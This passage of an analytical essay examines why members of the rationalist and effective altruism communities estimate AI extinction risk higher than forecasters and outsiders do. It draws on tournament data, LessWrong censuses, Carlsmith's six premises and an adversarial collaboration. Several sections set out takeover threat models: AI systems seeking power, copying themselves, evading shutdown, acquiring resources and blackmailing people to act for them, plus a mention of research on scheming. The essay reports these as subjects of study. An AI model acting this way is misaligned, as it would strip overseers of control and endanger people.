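Critics in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* focused on how the experts were chosen. One argued that the experts, about 40% of whom had attended a meetup, were nothing like AI experts in general, and that people already concerned about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a project. If so, the typical expert's estimate would be lower than 3% and closer to the superforecasters'.

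Another participant replied that many of the AI experts seemed to have given existential risk little more thought than the typical AI researcher, though he later said he was less sure of this. McCluskey similarly believed he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, he saw only part of the tournament, and the organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. If McCluskey is right about most of the experts, the XPT compares forecasters with people interested in the subject, and provides little evidence of how technical knowledge affects estimates.

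The difference in dropout rates also raises suspicion about which experts signed up. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that joining a months-long tournament is a strange decision for an academic but a normal one for a superforecaster, so the experts who took part would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI may kill everyone. He suggested recruiting a comparison group of academics who work on unrelated subjects to show how much of the worry comes from the kind of person who signs up. Dropouts probably did less to distort the estimates, because the medians for 2100 include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so most of those who left must have given a forecast first. Their departure would mainly have weakened the debate.

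Other critics doubted the superforecasters. Some participants complained of careless answers, such as rating an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. One said he had been counted as a superforecaster without deserving it. However, a few absurd answers barely affect a median, and Alexander found that both groups gave sensible and similar forecasts on topics with good data, such as global warming.

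A more basic complaint is that superforecasters' reputation for beating experts rests partly on an unfair comparison. According to one participant in the forum discussion, the study usually cited used a sophisticated algorithm to combine the superforecasters' answers, but took the experts' answers from a prediction market with few trades. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but it doesn't support the experts' estimate either.

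### Anchoring on earlier estimates

The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One critic thought the experts had stayed close to these numbers, while the superforecasters were less influenced by them or had noticed that most came from sources connected with effective altruism. If so, the experts' figure would partly repeat estimates that community members had already published.

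Both groups saw the same list, and the superforecasters' median was still less than a tenth of the most common number on it. The experts' 12% for catastrophe was higher than any number listed. The list could also have lowered some estimates. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme pessimist's position and hadn't wanted to exceed it. The list could have raised the lowest estimates and lowered the highest ones at the same time. The organisers would have needed to withhold it from a random half of the participants to measure its effect.

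Asking for percentages may have anchored estimates more strongly than any number on the list, since the public's estimates fell far when the organisers asked for odds in the form "1 in X". A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought tournament participants would be much less susceptible to this, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

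A critic answered that the effect on superforecasters and experts could be smaller than the effect on the public and still be large, because the public's estimates changed by a factor of nearly a million. He imagined that asking for odds would lower the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The medians would then be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the gap would disappear. Nothing suggests that the effect is nearly that large for either group, but even a modest difference in how the two groups respond to the format would change the odds ratio of 8.

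Finally, the forecasts are old. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers. By contrast, Metaculus users' estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% by the time Alexander wrote about the tournament that summer. If the XPT superforecasters' median had stayed at 2.13%, the odds ratio between the two groups would have grown from about 3 to about 8 in a year.

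## How founders and recruitment shaped members' views

The forecasting studies do not establish why people with ties to the communities tend to give higher estimates. One possible reason is a founder effect, the lasting influence of a community's earliest members on later members' beliefs. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about the dangers of AI years before effective altruism had a name, and many later members joined through websites, books and organisations that the two men or their readers had created.

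### From mailing lists to a foundation

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, and its first aim was to speed up the arrival of AGI. It changed direction in 2005, after its staff realised that a system far more capable than people might harm them or even wipe them out, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in the same decade. He traded ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than ten years, including about transhumanism, the view that people should welcome technology that takes them beyond present human limits. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew largely on ideas from the two institutes and made those ideas much better known.

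Blogs brought the same ideas to a wider readership. In the days of the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason better. They became the core texts of LessWrong. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a book-length fan fiction, and mentioned LessWrong in his notes to readers. Many prominent safety researchers credit his essays or the story with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

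Effective altruists came to the subject later and with more money. Their movement at first focused mostly on causes such as malaria nets and deworming, but it now directs tens of billions of dollars in grants and counts AI among its top concerns. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began its AI programme in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky. It had given the field about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and more than $205 million from January 2024 onwards, according to Transformer.

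Effective altruists still work on poverty. They make up a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, because they took it up when few others would. The movement may therefore seem more focused on AI to people in that field than to its own members.

Later members seem to have adopted the founders' subject and much of their vocabulary, but not their estimates of the risk. Campos and Schiff describe power shifting in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle to Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. All three expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems were easier to solve than MIRI did. Some rationalists now complain that Karnofsky's former foundation won't fund MIRI or most of the people who shaped the field. The disagreement is visible in the 2021 survey of AI risk specialists, where MIRI's staff were by far the most worried.

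Donors also influence who enters the field. EA-aligned donors fund much of MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that people in the field like to work with those they already know. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, said that strangers need checking that acquaintances don't. Joining the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires winning the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

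None of this requires a high P(doom), but someone who puts the danger at 0.1% has less reason to apply and probably has fewer friends in the community. Recruitment could therefore keep the average estimate high even if nobody asked applicants for theirs.

### Academic accounts of the founders' influence

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community increasingly shapes how companies,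 journalists and politicians think about AI.

Forecasting is one of the four activities, and this affects how members arrive at a P(doom). If Ahmed and colleagues are right, members learn from each other that a well-informed person should have an estimate, and they have usually seen several other people's estimates before settling on their own.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts most of this description, including the heavy reliance on trust and reputation and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike, but criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for proposing no standards for research. It would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. A LessWrong post with the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments, mostly about how hard the text was to read.

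An epistemic community can also be right. Particle physicists share methods, textbooks and close networks, and few people take this as a reason to doubt that electrons exist. But physicists also have a steady supply of experiments that could prove them wrong.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing the values behind the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as overlapping ideologies. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts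 both this history and Ahmed's description, and objects that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the public.

Other writers agree with part of this history. Campos and Schiff also begin their account with transhumanism, and Transformer notes that LessWrong hosts posts on "techno-eugenics". But finding out whether today's members share the eugenicists' prejudices would take evidence about the members themselves, not just about where their ideas came from. Gebru and Torres object mainly to the attempt to build AGI at all, rather than to P(doom), and advise researchers to work on systems with defined tasks instead. Members who want to halt the race to AGI could accept that advice for different reasons.

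The fear of AI also predates Yudkowsky and Bostrom, its supposed founders. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance came nearer as machines grew more efficient. People can therefore come to fear AI without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but the two men and their readers added institutions that could pass the fear on.

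The critics also have a network. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Someone who already believes this will like the founder account of P(doom), and someone who fears AI will be irritated by it.

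### Testing the founder account against the censuses

If the founders shaped members' views, many members should have read them. The LessWrong censuses show how people found the site.

| Route to LessWrong | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader since the Overcoming Bias days | 27.7% | 7.8% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 18.0% | 28.5% |
| Another blog | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 11.1% |
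| A search engine | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| An effective altruism site | Not reported | 4.0% |

In 2023 the Harry Potter story was still the largest single source of readers, even among people who had found the community within the past five years. Of that newer group, 21.5% had come through the story and 6.6% from an effective altruism site. The share of respondents who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose from 23.2% in 2011 to 38.2% in 2023. Only about 9% had never looked at them.

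Members could pay attention to AI risk without agreeing with the founders about it. The early censuses asked respondents which catastrophe they considered most likely or feared most, and the 2012 version specified a disaster that would kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. "Unfriendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals would be disastrous for people.

| Catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
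| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% |

Engineered pandemics came first in both years, and in 2012 AI also fell behind environmental collapse. These figures show that Yudkowsky's influence had limits. In 2011, 420 respondents had read at least about three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 180 people in the whole census named AI. Even if all 180 were among those 420, 57% of his most thorough readers didn't choose AI, the danger he had built an institute to prevent. The same calculation for 2012 gives at least 69%.

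This result counts against the founder account a little less than it seems to, because the Sequences are mainly about reasoning, and a reader could think AI more important than pandemics without thinking it the most likely cause of mass death this century. One LessWrong user found the result disappointing for MIRI, but another pointed out that if 83.5% had named AI, people would have called it groupthink.

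A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* found better evidence for the founders' influence. The commenter measured attachment to LessWrong by combining how much of the Sequences people had read, how long they had been in the community and their karma (points other users award for posts and comments). Among 822 respondents, those who were more attached thought a catastrophe before 2100 was more likely, expected the Singularity sooner and named unfriendly AI more often. Each pattern had less than a 1% chance of appearing if there was no real relationship. All three remained when the commenter left out time in the community. The comment doesn't give the size of the differences, so they could be real but small.

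The more attached members were also more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defends in the Sequences. Knowledge of physics seems to have mattered little. In 2012, people who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic equation, gave many-worlds a mean probability of 54.3%, and those who couldn't gave it 51.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most likely explanations are that LessWrong regulars learned the view from their reading, or that people who disliked Yudkowsky's views on the subject stopped reading.

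Reading the Sequences doesn't make members agree with Yudkowsky about everything. He recommends cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, but the more attached members gave it a lower chance of working than other members did. They were still more likely to have signed up or to be considering it.

LessWrong members also adopted some early fears and not others. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported an informal poll at a conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the same chance for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Three years later, four times as many census respondents named AI as named nanotechnology. The conference estimate for AI was also no higher than the typical AI researcher's in the ESPAI surveys from 2016 to 2023,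 so present-day members can't simply have taken their estimates of 25% or 30% from that meeting.

Members' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe from any cause rose from 20% in 2011 to 35% in 2023, and the mean rose from 32% to 42%. Wider reading of Yudkowsky can't explain much of this. The share of members who had read nearly all of his Sequences rose by 15 percentage points, so reading alone could raise the mean by 10 points only if those readers' estimates were 67 points higher than everyone else's (0.15 × 67 = 10). A gap that large would have been easy to see in 2011.

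Progress in AI is a more likely cause. Over the same period, the median date respondents gave for the Singularity moved from 2080 to 2040, as one would expect of people who had watched AI improve. But donors also built up the field and recruitment took off during those years, and each census reached different people, so the trend could reflect AI progress, a change in who was answering, or both.

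### Joining because of worry, or worrying because of joining

The 2011 pattern has more than one possible explanation. Reading the Sequences may make people worry about AI, or people who already worry may be more willing to read over a thousand pages by someone who shares their concern. Members who aren't worried may also leave over time, which would make long-time members more worried than newcomers even if nobody had changed their mind.

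Suppose 100 people join in the same year. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and half at 40%, for a mean of 25%. Over the next five years, 40 of those at 10% and 10 of those at 40% lose interest and leave. The 50 who remain have a mean of 34%, even though none of them has changed their estimate. A census comparing them with new members whose mean is 25% would make it look as if membership had raised estimates by nine percentage points.

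Turnover on this scale is realistic. The organiser of the 2012 census estimated that about 500 of his nearly 1,200 respondents had taken the previous one, and that about three-quarters of those who read the site without posting had not. AI may be one of the reasons people leave. In 2023 respondents rated, from 1 to 10, whether LessWrong's shift to so much AI content had been good for the world, and a fifth answered 4 or less. "AI content" was a common answer for both the best and the worst thing about the site.

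Asking the same people repeatedly would separate these explanations. Researchers would need to record newcomers' estimates as they arrive, before the community can affect them, and ask again a few years later. They would also need to follow similar people who never joined, because news about AI also changes opinions outside the community. Imagine that the newcomers' mean rises from 20% to 32%, while the non-joiners' rises from 10% to 15%. The gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 17. Membership can't have caused the original 10 points, but the additional 7 are the best estimate of its effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers must also keep surveying people who leave the community, or the loss of members with lower estimates could again be mistaken for persuasion.

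The censuses have not done this. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 write-up links an individual's answers across years. In 2012 the organiser had to estimate the number of returning respondents from several sources. In 2023 his successor wondered whether LessWrong had "basically the same people, just growing older", and followed bumps in the age charts from one year to the next to find out, but he couldn't tell. In 2011 the organiser had sorted the public data by age so that nobody could see when a person had responded.

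A private code that each respondent enters every year would solve the problem without revealing names. About half of the 279 people who took the 2024 census had taken an earlier one, so codes could have linked up to about 140 people to their previous answers. Most of them would have been established members, so their answers would show whether continued membership raises worry, but not what happened in the first few months, when the founders' writing may have the most effect.

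A single census allows a cruder test. People who came to LessWrong from a Harry Potter story were presumably not looking for a discussion of human extinction, whereas some of those who came from effective altruism sites may have been. If selection were the main explanation, the Harry Potter readers should be less worried, at least at first. Influence would look more important if they ended up just as worried. No published analysis appears to break down the catastrophe estimates this way, and the 2023 census has too little data to do so. Only 21 respondents came from an effective altruism site, so a difference of less than about 15 points could be due to chance.

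Neither side in the XPT persuaded the other, which suggests that hearing the case for concern isn't usually enough to convince a sceptic, although anonymous written threads are very different from a community where people find friends, partners and jobs. The audience at the Harvard talk was very worried before the speaker began, which must be partly because worried people were more likely to come.

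### When a belief's origin counts against it

Even if the founder account is entirely correct, it doesn't show that AI is safe. A member who fears AI only because she liked a story about Harry Potter and kept reading could still be right, just as many people are right that smoking causes cancer even though they believe it because a teacher told them so.

A belief's origin counts against it only if the belief would have spread equally well if it were false. In that case the belief may still be true, but the number of people who hold it isn't evidence either way, so anyone who raised their estimate of catastrophe because many clever people were worried should lower it again.

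Suppose an outsider reads the arguments and estimates a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then learns that a large community of worried people exists. If such a community had a 60% chance of forming in a world where AI is dangerous and a 20% chance in a world where it isn't, then by Bayes' rule its existence triples her odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. If the chance was 60% in both worlds, she stays at 5%, and nothing about the community's origin could lower her estimate to zero.

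Some of the steps that led from the founders to present-day members did not depend on whether AI is dangerous, but others may have. The fan fiction succeeded because of its plot and jokes, and it would have brought as many readers to LessWrong if AI were harmless. People would also still have hired their friends. MIRI's change of direction in 2005 is different because its staff had set out to build AGI quickly and came to the unwelcome conclusion that success might kill everyone. A sceptic can reply that they still assumed AGI would transform everything, and only changed their minds about whether that would be good.

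What happens after people join matters more than how they arrived, because a community that reliably corrects its mistakes can recover from an accidental start. Correcting estimates of extinction risk is seriously difficult, however, because extinction would be a unique and irreversible event, as Campos and Schiff point out, and there are few or no cases to learn from. Someone can hold a wrong estimate of extinction risk this century for life without ever facing the kind of evidence that a collapsed bridge gives an engineer whose theory is wrong.

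Some researchers who take the risks seriously also worry about groupthink. Transformer quotes a paper that compares current studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, with research on ape language half a century ago. The researchers who thought apes had learned language wanted it to be true and read too much into what they saw. According to the paper, a small set of overlapping authors from one close-knit community wrote most of the work on scheming, which makes groupthink a constant danger.

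The test applies equally to low estimates. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. A young academic in 2012 could have picked up this attitude from colleagues without examining any arguments, and would have done so whether or not AI was dangerous. The lack of worry among most of the profession was at the time about as uninformative about the danger as the worry among most of MIRI.

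### How many independent opinions there are

Shared origins also affect how much weight a group's average deserves. If 59 people estimate the length of a table by eye, their separate errors tend to cancel out, so the average is more accurate than most of the guesses. But if they all use the same misprinted ruler, the average will include the ruler's error, however many people take part.

A standard formula covers the cases in between. Let n be the number of people and r the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If each person's error has variance v, the variance of the group's average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent people would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

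m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For the 59 respondents at the 2026 Summit and a correlation of 0.3, this is 59/(1 + 58 × 0.3) = 59/18.4, or about 3. The table shows the results for groups of several sizes, including the 1,580 researchers in the latest ESPAI.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 59 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
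| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

As a group grows, the number of independent opinions it is worth approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, another hundred guests at the Summit would have added less than a tenth of one independent opinion. Ten people from a different intellectual tradition, whose errors had the same correlation with each other but none with the guests', would have added 2.7 independent opinions.

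The 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real correlation, and measuring it directly would require knowing the true probability of catastrophe. Members could agree because they share an error or because they all understand the evidence correctly. People who disagree can also share an error. The Summit's guests gave widely different answers, but those answers would be just as far apart if the same books had pushed every guest's estimate up by ten points.

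There are reasons to think it is well above zero among members. They have read many of the same texts, and the safety field has few links with neighbouring fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and then to the influence of effective altruism. It also mapped the connections between more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work within their own fields, with only fragile connections between the two.

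Outsiders' errors are probably correlated as well, so ESPAI's large sample is less reassuring than it seems. Conference authors share a training and a professional culture, and even a correlation of 0.05 between their errors would make 1,580 of them only as informative as about 20 independent respondents. Superforecasters can also share errors. As a group they underestimated the progress of language models, and having many forecasters did not correct the error.

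## Which assumptions separate members from outsiders

If members make correlated errors, the most likely cause is an assumption that most of them share and most outsiders don't. One way to look for it is to break P(doom) into smaller claims and ask people how probable each one is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known argument of this kind in 2021, when he was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. His report, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. Carlsmith asked how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the question into six premises.

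Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six gives the overall risk. The table shows Carlsmith's original numbers and those of two invented people: Lena, an effective altruist, and Tom, who belongs to neither community.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% | 75% |
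| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| All six | 5% | 17% | 1.6% |

Lena's total is ten times Tom's, although their estimates for each premise differ by at most 30 percentage points. Neither would sound unreasonable at any step. Even if Tom adopted Lena's number for the fifth premise, where his is furthest below hers in relative terms, his total would rise only to 3%.

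Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions on its questions. Carlsmith presented the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he disclosed that his employer had funded the work.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most about the third premise, which they put at 25%, and the fourth, which they put at 35%. A language model wrote the wiki's summary, so these figures are less reliable than Good Judgment's own. If they are right, using them in place of Carlsmith's would lower his total from 5% to 1.7%. Both premises are about whether people can control what AI systems aim for, not how capable the systems will be. Carlsmith later raised his total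 to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of MIRI also reviewed the report and put the risk above 77%, using only three steps with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He worried, among other things, about the "multi-stage fallacy", in which people divide an event into many steps, tend to give each one a moderate probability, and overlook other routes to the same result. This can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten necessary steps at 70% each give a combined probability below 3%. But using fewer steps doesn't make the estimates right, and a reader who doubts Soares's 95% for the difficulty of alignment has no smaller claims to check it against.

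### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had the two sides talk to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this follow-up to the XPT as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A later version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

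The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The institute then looked for 11 "concerned" participants likely to answer above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and several had good forecasting records.

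Being referred by effective altruists isn't the same as being a member, but no other study has come as close to presenting the communities' case directly to outsiders for weeks. The institute chose both groups for their opinions, so the gap between them can't be used to estimate the gap between typical members and outsiders. The study is more useful for learning what the disagreement is about.

Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

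The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
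| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The odds ratio between the medians fell from about 330 to about 210. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the interest that governments and the public had begun to take in AI risk that spring, rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

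Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other group's own account of its views. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can repeat an argument without having absorbed it. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate had risen by only 0.02 percentage points, although they had spent far longer on the subject than most people ever will.

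### Where the two groups disagreed

A survey during the project asked about a wider range of outcomes. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The figures are medians.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but isn't widely used | 4% | 20% |
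| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups agreed on something close to Carlsmith's first premise. They differed somewhat on the second, because the sceptics thought that high costs or a collective decision might keep powerful AI out of wide use. That doubt could lower the sceptics' estimates by about a quarter at most, which is small compared with the 600-fold difference over intentional extinction.

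Much of that difference comes from expectations about AI systems' goals. Many concerned participants accepted "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. If so, a system could come into conflict with people without hating them. The sceptics thought this was possible but had seen no good reason to consider it likely. They argued that killing everyone would serve few of the goals a system might have, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to get things done. They also expected systems trained on human data to pick up human values. A concerned participant replied that a system could copy human behaviour in training without working like a human mind, and then behave quite differently in a new situation.

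The other large disagreement was about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought humans would stay in charge until 2450, though three of the 11 thought AI would never displace them. The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt both. Concerned participants answered that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that a system wouldn't need robots if it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

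The sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, their median was 1% and the other group's was 32%, an odds ratio of about 47. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore explains part of the gap, but a large disagreement remains without it.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the list of bad outcomes also included the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being.

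| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for each period add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Broadening the list of outcomes did more to close the gap between the groups than extending the deadline, though the longer deadline gets most of the attention. The broader list lowered the odds ratio from about 210 to 6.5 with the deadline still at 2100, and the extra nine centuries then lowered it to 1.6. The sceptics gave a higher median probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people misusing AI would make human life much worse by 2100.

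### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned 33 of them into questions due to resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. Take the pair of participants for whom its effect was typical. Yael, in the concerned group, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.20%. (Both names are aliases.)

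| | Chance of this finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A negative finding would narrow it, because Yael would become slightly less worried. When the two cases are weighted by how likely the pair think they are, the expected gap shrinks by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

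This doesn't prove that the disagreement is unrelated to the near future. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, since that possibility alone would bring their present estimate above 0.1%. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. But some favourite topics of debate were nearly irrelevant. For example, whether AI noticeably speeds up American economic growth by 2030 made no difference to the median participant in either group.

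Explosive economic growth would not settle the disagreement either. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the two groups' answers. But when participants imagined that such growth had happened, ten raised their estimates of catastrophe, eight lowered them and four didn't change them. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

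In *Conditional Trees*, a second project from the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The team wrote 75 questions based on the interviews and had eight sceptical forecasters rate how informative each answer would be. It then compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

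The best of the 13 questions asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. To the sceptics, it was worth only 6.3% as much as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question from the forecasting sites was worth 0.28%. The sceptics learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the specialists also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. That fits the earlier study, in which the sceptics wanted demonstrations and weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments. McCaslin and colleagues caution that all their specialists were worried and all their superforecasters doubtful, so the difference could come from training or forecasting skill as easily as from views about AI.

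### Numbers for events without precedent

Both sides in these studies agreed to estimate the probability of the end of humanity, but many researchers outside the communities may never have done so before taking a survey.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was struck by the contrast between machine-learning researchers' survey answers and their behaviour. About half gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, yet the field didn't act as if its work might kill everyone. He suggested four differences in mindset:

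- **Caution about predictions or about decisions.** Someone forecasting the income of a toll bridge is cautious if she assumes few cars will use it. The engineer is cautious if he assumes many heavy lorries will. Bensinger thinks researchers make modest predictions about AI when they should be designing for the heavy load.
- **Waiting for an alarm.** People put off acting until some clear signal makes worry respectable, and Bensinger doubts that such a signal will come.
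- **Relying on the familiar.** Researchers treat AGI as another machine-learning system, although they wouldn't claim that it will resemble current systems in the ways that matter.
- **Thinking of extinction in the abstract.** People discuss the death of everyone calmly because it feels like a story, and would react quite differently to the illness of one child.

Only the third assumption bears directly on a person's P(doom). The other three could explain why one person with an estimate of 10% changes career while another with the same estimate goes back to working on image recognition.

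One critic thought Bensinger wrongly assumed that the researchers share his picture of the future but make poor choices in response. In the critic's view, most of them distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, so they don't seriously consider extinction, and the numbers they give when surveyed don't reflect beliefs they already held.

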